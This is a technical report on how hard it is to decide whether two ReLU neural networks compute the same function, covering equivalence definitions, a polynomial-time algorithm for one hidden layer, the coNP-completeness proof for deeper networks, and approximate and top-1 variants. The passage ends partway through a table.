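# Deciding Whether Two Neural Networks Compute the Same Function: How Hard It Is and What Follows for Model Comparison and Auditing

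## What "the same function" means and how difficulty is measured

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the network then computes a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. They can also have nearly equal weights and disagree on an input that nobody has tried. Equivalence checking is the problem of deciding whether two networks compute the same function.

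The problem comes up whenever one network has to replace another. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) gives examples such as compressing a large network to fit on a cheap device, or retraining a network so that tiny malicious changes to its input no longer cause errors. The same question arises when a finished model is fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, and when a company claims that the model it serves today is the one that outsiders tested last month.

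### Weights and functions

Most of the theory concerns feedforward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through one or more hidden layers of units to an output layer, with no loops. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output layer also computes weighted sums but does not apply the ReLU. A network with d hidden layers has d + 1 rounds of weighted sums, so some papers call a network with two hidden layers a "three-layer network". In this report, depth means the number of hidden layers.

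Eleftheriadis and colleagues work through a small case with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units compute

h₁ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1),

and the outputs are 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2. On the input (1, 0) the first unit's sum is −1, so the unit is off and outputs 0. The second unit outputs 2, and the network's outputs are 0 and −2. On the input (0, 0) both units are on, and the outputs are 3 and −1. While the same units stay on, the outputs vary linearly with the input; the slope can change only where a unit switches. The whole function consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The record of which units are on for a given input is its activation pattern, and n hidden units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is where the trouble with checking every case begins.

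Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = 3 the first unit outputs 3 and the second 0, and for x = −3 it is the other way round. Other weights give the same function:

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) |
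| First unit rescaled | 2, −1 | ½, 1 | ½ ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x) |

A program that compared the three lists of weights number by number would classify them as three different networks. The swap works in a layer of any width, and the units in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways. The rescaling works for every positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so infinitely many weight settings compute the same function.

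Two networks can compute the same function even if they have different numbers of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, compare ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one. Both return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Weight changes that leave the function the same, such as swapping and rescaling, are called parameter symmetries. A later section gives the full list and discusses when no others exist.

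Conversely, two networks with nearly identical weights can compute different functions. For example, we can add a third hidden unit, ReLU(x − 1000), to the absolute-value network. Networks A and B are identical except for this unit's outgoing weight, which is 0 in A and 0.001 in B. They agree on every input up to 1000, but their outputs differ by 1 at x = 2000, and the gap keeps growing as x increases.

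### Three kinds of equivalence

"The same" can mean several things, and the definitions differ in what they require at each allowed input.

- **Exact equivalence:** the two networks give the same output on every allowed input.
- **ε-equivalence:** their outputs differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε on every allowed input. When a network has several outputs, the largest of the individual differences is a common measure, though Eleftheriadis and colleagues also allow the sum of the differences or the Euclidean distance.
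- **Top-1 equivalence:** two classifiers choose the same class, the one with the highest output, on every allowed input.

Suppose one classifier gives three classes the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and another gives them (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). On this input, the scores are not exactly equal, but they agree within a tolerance of 0.2, though not 0.05, and both networks choose the second class. Exact equivalence implies agreement within any tolerance, and it also implies the same choice of class if both classifiers break ties by the same rule. Neither of these weaker definitions implies the other. Scores of (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) are almost equal but lead to different choices, while (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) lead to the same choice even though they are far apart.

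ε-equivalence has a further oddity, which matters for models that go through many updates: it does not carry over from one step to the next. If version 2 is within ε of version 1, and version 3 is within ε of version 2, version 3 may be almost 2ε away from version 1. After ten such updates the only guarantee left is 10ε. Exact and top-1 equivalence do carry over.

All three definitions depend on which inputs are allowed, so a claim that two networks are equivalent must specify the inputs. Theorists often allow all real numbers. In practice inputs have limits. Pixel brightness, for instance, usually runs from 0 to 255. An allowed set with a lower and an upper limit for each input is called a box. Networks A and B are exactly equivalent on the box from −1000 to 1000. On the box from −2000 to 2000 they are ε-equivalent for every ε above 1, and on the whole real line they are not ε-equivalent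 for any ε.

A person who calls a model "unchanged" most likely means exact equivalence on the inputs that the model accepts, so that each input still produces the same output as before. A developer may mean something stronger, that nobody has modified the file of weights. That implies exact equivalence if the surrounding software is also the same, but the swapped absolute-value network shows that the file can change without changing the function. Someone who has rounded the weights to save memory and still says "unchanged" can only mean ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence, and ought to say which. Eleftheriadis and colleagues regard exact equivalence as often too strong a requirement for replacing one network with another, but it is the natural reading when checking a claim that nothing has changed.

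### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how fast the running time must grow as the input gets longer. For equivalence checking, the input is the two networks, written in bits. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) follows the usual convention that every weight is a whole number or a fraction, so that it takes up finitely many bits.

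An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of length n grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k, which is usually all that "fast" means in this field. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates, short pieces of evidence that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of Sudoku, where a finished grid takes seconds to check even though filling it in can be painstaking.

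The standard example in NP is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula whose variables can be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take

(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y).

Setting x to false and y to true satisfies all three brackets, so the answer is yes, and that choice of values is the certificate. Adding a fourth bracket, (x OR NOT y), changes the answer to no, because each bracket excludes a different one of the four possible choices. Four choices are easy to check, but a formula with 300 variables has about 10⁹⁰, and nobody knows a form of short evidence that would prove the "no" for every unsatisfiable formula.

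The class coNP is defined like NP, except that its problems have short certificates for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. For example, deciding whether a formula is false for every choice of values is in coNP, because a single choice that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast translation that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. SAT is NP-complete, and so is finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands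 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all of them.

### Proving difference and proving sameness

Equivalence checking has the same asymmetry as the coNP example. Naming the input 2000 is enough to prove that networks A and B differ, because anyone can run both networks on it and see two different outputs. Such an input is called a counterexample, and it proves the networks differ regardless of their size or how the input was found.

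Two networks compute the same function only if they agree on every allowed input. A million tests of A and B on numbers below 1000 would all show agreement, even though A and B differ on other inputs. Testing every input can be infeasible even when the number of allowed inputs is finite. For example, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

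Some equivalent pairs have a short proof that they compute the same function. If network B is network A with its units in a different order, the list of swaps is a certificate that a checker can confirm quickly. Zhang and Bölcskei prove more generally that any two ReLU networks that compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1, and that meet a mild technical condition, are connected by a finite chain of rewriting steps, each following a fixed rule of logic. The chain is only guaranteed to be finite, so it could be far too long to write down. If every equivalent pair had a proof of sameness that a checker could confirm in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class, because equivalence is coNP-complete. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are the same.

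An older version of the problem is deciding whether two Boolean circuits compute the same function. Boolean circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that work on true and false. Deciding whether two of them are equivalent is coNP-complete. The main step of the proof is to turn a formula into a circuit and check whether it is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs false. The two are equivalent exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula, which is true of the four-bracket formula above but not the three-bracket one. A method for comparing circuits would therefore also decide unsatisfiability.

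ReLU units can compute the gates. With 1 for true and 0 for false, NOT x is 1 − x, x AND y is ReLU(x + y − 1), and x OR y is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). Comparing ReLU networks is therefore plausibly at least as hard as comparing circuits. This doesn't prove it, because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.4, where these formulas don't correspond to any gate. The next section proves it using networks with only two hidden layers.

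### What a hardness theorem means

If a problem is coNP-complete, no polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result about an infinite family of network pairs, and it does not imply that any particular pair is hard to compare. No single pair can be hard in this sense, because the answer is either "yes" or "no" and some trivial program prints the correct one. The family also contains many easy pairs, such as two identical files or two networks that disagree on the first input tested.

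SAT shows how wide the gap between worst-case and practical difficulty can be. Fortnow observes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algorithms for NP-complete problems such as SAT are now so good that people seldom meet an instance they cannot solve unless they look for one. This success may not carry over to neural networks, whose instances look quite different, so the performance of equivalence-checking programs has to be measured. Someone who wants to hide a change might also deliberately look for a pair of networks that is hard to compare, which ordinary fine-tuning does not aim to produce. The theorem does not show how to construct such a pair.

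The condition "unless P = NP" is still needed. Researchers used AI to settle several famous problems in 2026, but Fortnow and Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* both reported on 3 December that P versus NP was still open. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in this at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each bracket, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for n variables and some fixed c above zero. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model found, has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. That is less than exponential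 but not polynomial, so it does not refute the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The completeness theorems hold whether or not P = NP, because their reductions do. Only the further conclusion that complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm needs P ≠ NP. Lower bounds on running time that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer have that support, including some that Stargalla and colleagues derived for counting the linear pieces of a ReLU network.

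OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for anyone running a solver. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P = NP might not change practice, because the algorithm behind it could be polynomial and still too slow to use.

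## The proof that exact equivalence is coNP-complete for two hidden layers

Stargalla and colleagues studied how hard it is to count the linear pieces of a ReLU network's function, and their theorem on equivalence is a corollary of that work. A polynomial-time algorithm decides exact equivalence for networks with one hidden layer, but the problem is coNP-complete for every fixed depth of two or more hidden layers. Both results allow all real inputs, and both proofs begin by replacing the two networks with one.

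### The difference of two networks

Two ReLU networks N and N′ with the same inputs and the same number of hidden layers can be combined into one ReLU network D that computes the output of N minus the output of N′. D contains N and N′ side by side, reading the same input, with no weights between the units of one and the units of the other. It has the same number of hidden layers as each of them and is about as large as the two together. N and N′ compute the same function exactly when D outputs 0 on every input. Networks with several outputs need one subtraction per output.

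If one network has fewer hidden layers than the other, extra layers with two units per output can carry its output forward unchanged, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for every number z. From here on, the question is whether a single network is zero everywhere.

### One hidden layer

A network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m units computes

D(x) = c + v₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ),

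where wⱼ stands for the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ for its bias and vⱼ for its outgoing weight. Unit j switches on or off where wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0. This equation describes a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and in general a flat surface known as a hyperplane. D can have a crease only along these hyperplanes, and a single crease proves that D is not zero everywhere. However, units with the same hyperplane can cancel each other's creases, as ReLU(z) and −ReLU(−z) do when they add up to z.

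The algorithm therefore sorts the units into groups that share a hyperplane. Two units share one when the weights and bias of the first are a multiple of those of the second. In each group, pick one unit as a reference, with weights w and bias b, and write the weights and bias of unit j as λⱼw and λⱼb, where λⱼ may be negative. Now cross the hyperplane from the side where w·x + b is negative to the side where it is positive. If λⱼ is positive, unit j switches on and adds vⱼλⱼw to the slope of D. If λⱼ is negative, unit j switches off and takes vⱼλⱼw away, which is the same as adding vⱼ|λⱼ|w. The creases in the group cancel exactly when

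Σ vⱼ|λⱼ| = 0,

with the sum running over the units in the group. Units whose incoming weights are all 0 never switch, so the algorithm can treat them as constants.

If any group fails this test, D has a crease and the two networks differ. If every group passes, D is affine, meaning it has the form a·x + d for some fixed a and d. An affine function of n inputs is zero everywhere if it is zero at n + 1 points that do not all lie on one hyperplane, so it is enough to check D at the origin and at the n points with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Grouping the units takes at most about m² comparisons, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time.

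Here is a pair of networks with two inputs and three hidden units each:

P(x₁, x₂) = ½ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

The difference P − Q has six units, which switch on three lines.

| Line | Units in P − Q | Sum for the group |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ | ½ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) and −ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | ½ · 2 − 1 · 1 = 0 |
| x₂ = 0 | ReLU(x₂) and −ReLU(−x₂) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
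| x₁ = 0 | −ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Every crease cancels, so P − Q is affine. Both networks output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so P − Q is zero at three points that do not lie on one line. It is therefore zero everywhere, and P and Q are exactly equivalent. Both compute the larger of the two inputs, although no reordering or rescaling of units turns one network into the other.

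If further training changes the last outgoing weight of P from −1 to −0.9, the sum for the line x₂ = 0 becomes 0.1, so a crease remains and the networks differ. At least one of three points is then a counterexample: a point on the line that lies on none of the other lines, and two points at the same short distance on either side of it. D can't be zero at all three, because its value in the middle would then be the average of the other two, which a crease rules out. For example, with (1, 0) in the middle and steps of ½ in x₂, the changed P outputs 1.05 at (1, −½), where Q outputs 1.

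The algorithm reads the weights, so its answer does not depend on a choice of test inputs. For the networks A and B of the previous section, which agree on every input up to 1000, the difference B − A is 0.001 · ReLU(x − 1000) once the shared units cancel. The only remaining group sums to 0.001, so the algorithm immediately reports a difference. If the allowed inputs form a box, the algorithm can skip hyperplanes that miss the box's interior and choose its n + 1 points inside the box. It then correctly finds A and B equivalent between −1000 and 1000. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) had already given a similar test for networks without biases.

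The easy case depends on inputs that vary continuously. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that if each input can only be 0 or 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with three hidden units and a thresholded output always outputs 0. The proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Each input assigns one number to a group. Let s be the first group's total minus the second's. Then ReLU(s + 1) − 2ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − 1) is 1 if s = 0 and 0 if s is any other whole number, so the network's output is nonzero only on an equal split. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the same network clearly does not always output 0, because some fractional inputs make s = 0 whether or not an equal split exists.

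### Turning a formula into a network

A unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. The surface on which it switches can therefore bend wherever a first-layer unit switches, so the algorithm can no longer read it off the weights as a single hyperplane. The unit might also stay off for every input. Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding whether a single second-layer unit ever switches on is already as hard as SAT.

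The reduction takes a formula with n variables and m clauses and builds a network with one input per variable. A corner is an input whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a first-layer unit that applies ReLU to 1 minus the sum of the clause's entries, where NOT x counts as 1 − x. The clause (x₁ OR x₂) becomes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and (NOT x₁ OR x₂) becomes ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂), or ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At a corner, the unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of these outputs, S(x), is therefore the number of false clauses at that corner, and the corner satisfies the formula exactly when S(x) = 0.

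For a small positive number ε, the network ReLU(ε − S(x)) outputs ε at corners that satisfy the formula and 0 at the other corners. This is not enough for the proof, because the output can be positive between corners even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the previous section's unsatisfiable formula consists of the four clauses (x₁ OR x₂), (NOT x₁ OR x₂), (x₁ OR NOT x₂) and (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂). At (½, ½), every one of its clause terms is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, so the network outputs ε.

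Stargalla and colleagues solve this with a function T that is 0 at the corners and negative everywhere else. For a single coordinate, the expression

d(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) + 2ReLU(x − 1)

gives the distance from x to 0 or to 1, whichever is nearer. T(x) is minus the sum of these distances over all n coordinates. The complete network computes

F(x) = ReLU(T(x) + ε − S(x)), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

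The first hidden layer consists of the four units for each variable and the unit for each clause. The second hidden layer contains only the outer ReLU.

If some corner satisfies the formula, T and S are both 0 there and F outputs ε. If no corner satisfies it, F is 0 everywhere, which we show in two cases. If an input has a coordinate at least ε away from both 0 and 1, T(x) is at most −ε, so the sum inside the outer ReLU is at most 0 and F outputs 0. Any other input has all its coordinates within ε of those of some corner. That corner makes at least one clause false, and the clause's term is 1 at the corner. A clause has at most n entries, so moving each coordinate by at most ε lowers the term by at most nε, to no less than 1 − nε. This lower limit equals ε because ε = 1/(n + 1). S(x) is therefore at least ε, so the sum inside the outer ReLU is again at most 0 and F outputs 0.

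### A formula with two variables

The formula (NOT x₁) AND (x₁ OR x₂) has one satisfying assignment, with x₁ false and x₂ true. With two variables ε is ⅓, and the network computes

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(T(x₁, x₂) + ⅓ − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)).

T is 0 at all four corners, so only the clause terms differ there.

| Corner | Term for NOT x₁ | Term for x₁ OR x₂ | Sum inside the outer ReLU | Output |
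|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −⅔ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −⅔ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −⅔ | 0 |

The function has a small peak around (0, 1) that falls to 0 before either coordinate has moved by more than ⅓, and it is flat everywhere else.

Now add the clause (NOT x₂), which makes the formula unsatisfiable. Its term is ReLU(x₂), and the three clause terms together are

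ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so this total is at least x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₁ − x₂) = 1 for all real x₁ and x₂. Since T is never positive, the sum inside the outer ReLU is at most ⅓ − 1 = −⅔, and the network is identically zero. In the four-clause formula, the clause terms alone would not make the network identically zero, because they vanish at (½, ½). T equals −1 there, so the sum inside the outer ReLU is again −⅔.

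F is equivalent to a network whose weights are all 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so an algorithm for equivalence could also decide unsatisfiability. Deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so equivalence is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Adding layers that copy a value forward extends the argument from two hidden layers to any larger fixed number.

The networks in the proof are small by current standards. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses gives 4 · 300 + 1,200 = 2,400 units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. On many of these networks, random testing would have almost no chance of finding a nonzero output. For example, if a formula with 30 variables has one satisfying assignment, F is nonzero only where every coordinate is within 1/31 of the corner for that assignment, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁴ of the box of inputs between 0 and 1. Someone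 who recognised the construction could test only the corners, about a billion of them, but with 300 variables there would be too many corners to test.

The same construction also covers pairs of nearly identical networks, a case closer to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. We can attach F to any network with two or more hidden layers by sharing the inputs and adding F's output to the network's own. If we set the outgoing weight of F's last unit to 0 in one copy and to 1 in another, the copies differ in a single weight and compute the same function exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The problem therefore remains hard in the worst case even when we know that only one weight has changed, and which one. F never exceeds 1/(n + 1), but a larger outgoing weight can make its peaks arbitrarily high, so the difficulty does not depend on the difference between the outputs being small.

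### Why the second layer matters

There is another way to see why the difficulty starts at two hidden layers. For a network with one hidden layer, it is easy to decide whether the output is ever nonzero, but NP-complete to decide whether it is ever positive. Froese and colleagues proved the latter even for networks with one output and no biases. Adding a ReLU after the output removes the negative values, so the new network is nonzero exactly where the old one was positive. The extra ReLU forms a second hidden layer, so the hard question becomes whether a network with two hidden layers is equivalent to zero. Stargalla and colleagues mention this as an alternative proof of their result, but they prefer their own construction because its nonzero pieces stay bounded, which they need for their results on approximate counting. In a network without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number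 multiplies the output by the same number, so every nonzero piece extends to infinity.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), which counts the output as one of the three layers, uses the same approach, starting from a graph problem. The graph's nodes come in k colours, and the question is whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, all connected to each other. An earlier construction turns the graph into a one-hidden-layer network whose maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. For k = 4, the maximum is 10 if the group exists and at most 9 otherwise, so subtracting 9.5 from the output and applying a ReLU gives a network that is zero everywhere exactly when the group does not exist.

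*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) handles fractional inputs without the penalty that Stargalla and colleagues' T imposes. For each variable x, its network computes 2x − 1 to represent x and 1 − 2x to represent NOT x, and clips both values to between 0 and 1. At most one of them is above 0, and both are 0 at x = ½. The network adds up these values within each clause, caps each total at 1 and sums the totals. At a corner, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. At any other input, the output is no higher than at the corner to which the input rounds, so the maximum always occurs at a corner.

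### An activation pattern as a certificate of difference

Completeness also requires that equivalence belong to coNP, which means that every pair of networks that compute different functions has a short proof of the difference. An input on which the networks differ can serve as this proof, but because inputs are real numbers, the argument for membership in coNP must also limit how many digits that input needs.

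Stargalla and colleagues instead use an activation pattern of the difference network D, with one bit per hidden unit to record whether it is on. Given the pattern, every ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0, so the checker can work through the layers and express each unit's sum, and the final output, as an affine function of the input. The numbers in these functions stay short enough for the computation to take polynomial time. Each unit that is on must have a positive sum, and each unit that is off must have a sum of at most 0. Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether the inputs that meet these conditions form a region with positive volume. If they do, and the output's affine function is not identically zero, D is nonzero somewhere in the region.

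The requirement of positive volume excludes cases in which an affine function is not identically zero but vanishes on the region, as x₁ − x₂ does on the line x₁ = x₂. A certificate that meets this requirement exists whenever the networks differ. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so if D is nonzero at one point, it is nonzero throughout a small ball around that point. The regions of finitely many activation patterns cover the ball, so at least one of them must fill part of its volume.

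For the satisfiable formula above, D is F itself and has eleven hidden units. One certificate marks ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(x₂ − ½), ReLU(x₂ − 1) and the outer unit as on and the other six as off. The checker derives the output x₁ − x₂ + 4/3. The conditions define a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (0, 4/3) and (−1/6, 7/6), so the certificate is valid. Any point inside the triangle is a counterexample. For instance, F outputs about 0.18 at (−0.05, 1.1).

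A single pattern cannot prove that two networks compute the same function. A checker would need to know that the output is zero on the region of every possible pattern, and eleven units already allow 2,048 patterns. Most of these patterns describe empty regions, but with thousands of units, no known method can always quickly rule out a nonzero output in every region.

Wurm points out that this kind of argument follows from a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 about statements built from linear inequalities over the real numbers. The theorem covers the statement "there is an input on which these two networks differ" because each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases and the weights are fixed numbers. Deciding whether a statement of the form "there is an x such that …" is true is in NP by Sontag's theorem, so non-equivalence is in NP and equivalence is in coNP.

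### Running time

The simplest complete algorithm for equivalence solves linear programs for every activation pattern of D, so its running time is exponential in the number of hidden units. Stargalla and colleagues studied how much of this growth is unavoidable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables. They concluded that no algorithm can decide equivalence in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, for networks with n inputs and two or more hidden layers. They also ruled out an exponent that grows more slowly than the square root of the network's size in bits.

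These bounds were stated for counting linear pieces and for deciding whether there are more than a given number of them. They also apply to equivalence because the reduction is the same. F has one input per variable, so an equivalence algorithm that ran in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ would solve 3-SAT in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾. The square root appears because F needs on the order of n² + nm bits, and the square root of that is at most about n + m.

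Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026, described in the previous section, runs in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, so this argument no longer excludes either running time. This does not give a faster algorithm for equivalence, because the reduction translates formulas into networks. Networks can also be translated into formulas, since SAT is NP-complete, but the resulting formula can have far more variables than the network has inputs. A running time that is subexponential in the number of variables may therefore not be subexponential in the number of inputs.

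### How the proof developed

The first hardness proofs concerned verification, a more general problem. Verification means deciding whether a network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. Equivalence is a special case, because two networks are equivalent exactly when the difference network never outputs a value above or below 0. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for verifying ReLU networks, with a proof that verification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found errors in both halves of that proof but saw no reason to doubt the theorem.

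Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is in NP used an input as the certificate but gave no limit on its length. Sälzer and Lange fixed this by using the on-or-off state of each ReLU as the certificate and finding the input with a linear program, much as in the proof above. The linear program also gives the missing limit, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Two different networks therefore always have a counterexample of polynomial length, so the input itself can also serve as the certificate.

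The error in the other half came from fractional inputs. To force each input close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues used the expression

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

and claimed that for x between 0 and 1 its value lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But for ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2 both terms are 0, so the value passes the test although x is neither near 0 nor near 1. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. A verification task can simply demand that this output be 0. Equivalence has no such side conditions, which is why the reduction to equivalence needs a function like T that switches the network off at fractional inputs. Sälzer and Lange first published their repairs in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Katz and colleagues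 had by then fixed the hardness half in an extended version of their own paper, but not the other half.

The first proofs for equivalence itself needed deeper networks. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) showed that exact equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete through a chain of reductions in which the encoding of SAT alone has six hidden layers. An earlier reduction by Wang (2022), for deciding whether a network has more than a given number of linear pieces, needed depth logarithmic in the number of variables. Stargalla and colleagues found the exact boundary by giving a polynomial-time algorithm for one hidden layer and proving coNP-completeness for two or more.

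The boundary applies only to exact equivalence. Verification is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, as Sälzer and Lange proved, because its conditions can require an output of a particular size, not just a nonzero one. ε-equivalence also involves the size of an output. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved it coNP-complete by a reduction from Katz and colleagues' problem, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repaired a proof of its membership in coNP that also relied on guessing an input.

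## Approximate equality, and restrictions on size, precision and noise

The proof in the previous section concerns exact equality, with exact arithmetic and any number of inputs. When someone compares two real models, small differences in the outputs may not matter, and the networks may have few inputs, narrow layers or low-precision weights. Few of these conditions make the worst case easier. Allowing a tolerance makes it harder, because the problem is then coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

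### Allowing small differences, or comparing only the chosen class

ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are both coNP-complete. For ε-equivalence, the proof in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* starts from the verification problem, with linear conditions on an input x and on the output N(x). Each condition puts an upper limit on a weighted sum. Let e(x) be the largest amount by which any of these sums exceeds its limit, counted as negative if all the sums stay below their limits. Then x solves the verification problem exactly when e(x) ≤ 0. A ReLU network can compute e(x), because the larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), and repeating this step in pairs finds the largest number in a list.

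The proof compares N with a second network that adds ReLU(ε − e(x)), capped at 2ε, to the output of N. The added amount is at least ε exactly where e(x) ≤ 0, so the two networks are ε-equivalent exactly when the verification problem has no solution.

The same idea almost works for top-1 equivalence. One classifier always outputs class 1, and the other gives class 1 the score e(x) and class 2 the score −e(x). The second classifier outputs class 2 only where e(x) < 0. If x meets a limit exactly, e(x) is 0 and the scores tie, which does not count as a disagreement. The two classifiers could therefore be top-1 equivalent even though the verification problem has a solution.

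For this reason top-1 equivalence needed its own proof, which *Revisiting Differential Verification* gave. The proof first shows that verification remains NP-complete when every condition is strict, meaning that each sum must be less than its limit. The reduction from SAT now has to force the inputs close to 0 or 1 using only strict conditions. It clips each input to between 0 and 1 and requires ε − x + ReLU(2x − 1) to be positive, which happens only within ε of 0 or 1. To check a certificate, a linear program tightens every strict condition by a margin δ and maximizes δ. A solution exists exactly when the largest δ is above 0. With strict conditions, the two classifiers disagree exactly at the solutions, as the reduction requires.

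### One hidden layer is enough once there is a tolerance

Both of these reductions use several hidden layers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) translates a SAT formula into a network with a single hidden layer and calculates the network's maximum when every input is between 0 and 1. Together with a lower limit on the output, this calculation shows that ε-equivalence is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer.

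The formula has m clauses with three entries each. As before, the entry x has the value x, and NOT x has the value 1 − x. Let A be the average of the three values in a clause. Each clause gets four hidden units:

- one unit per entry, which computes ReLU(v − ½) for an entry with value v and has outgoing weight ⅔
- one further unit, which computes ReLU(A − ⅓) and has outgoing weight −1.

The output g(x) is the sum over all clauses. At a corner of the box, each true entry adds ⅔ · ½ = ⅓, and the additional unit subtracts anything beyond the first ⅓.

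| True entries in the clause | Three entry units | Further unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
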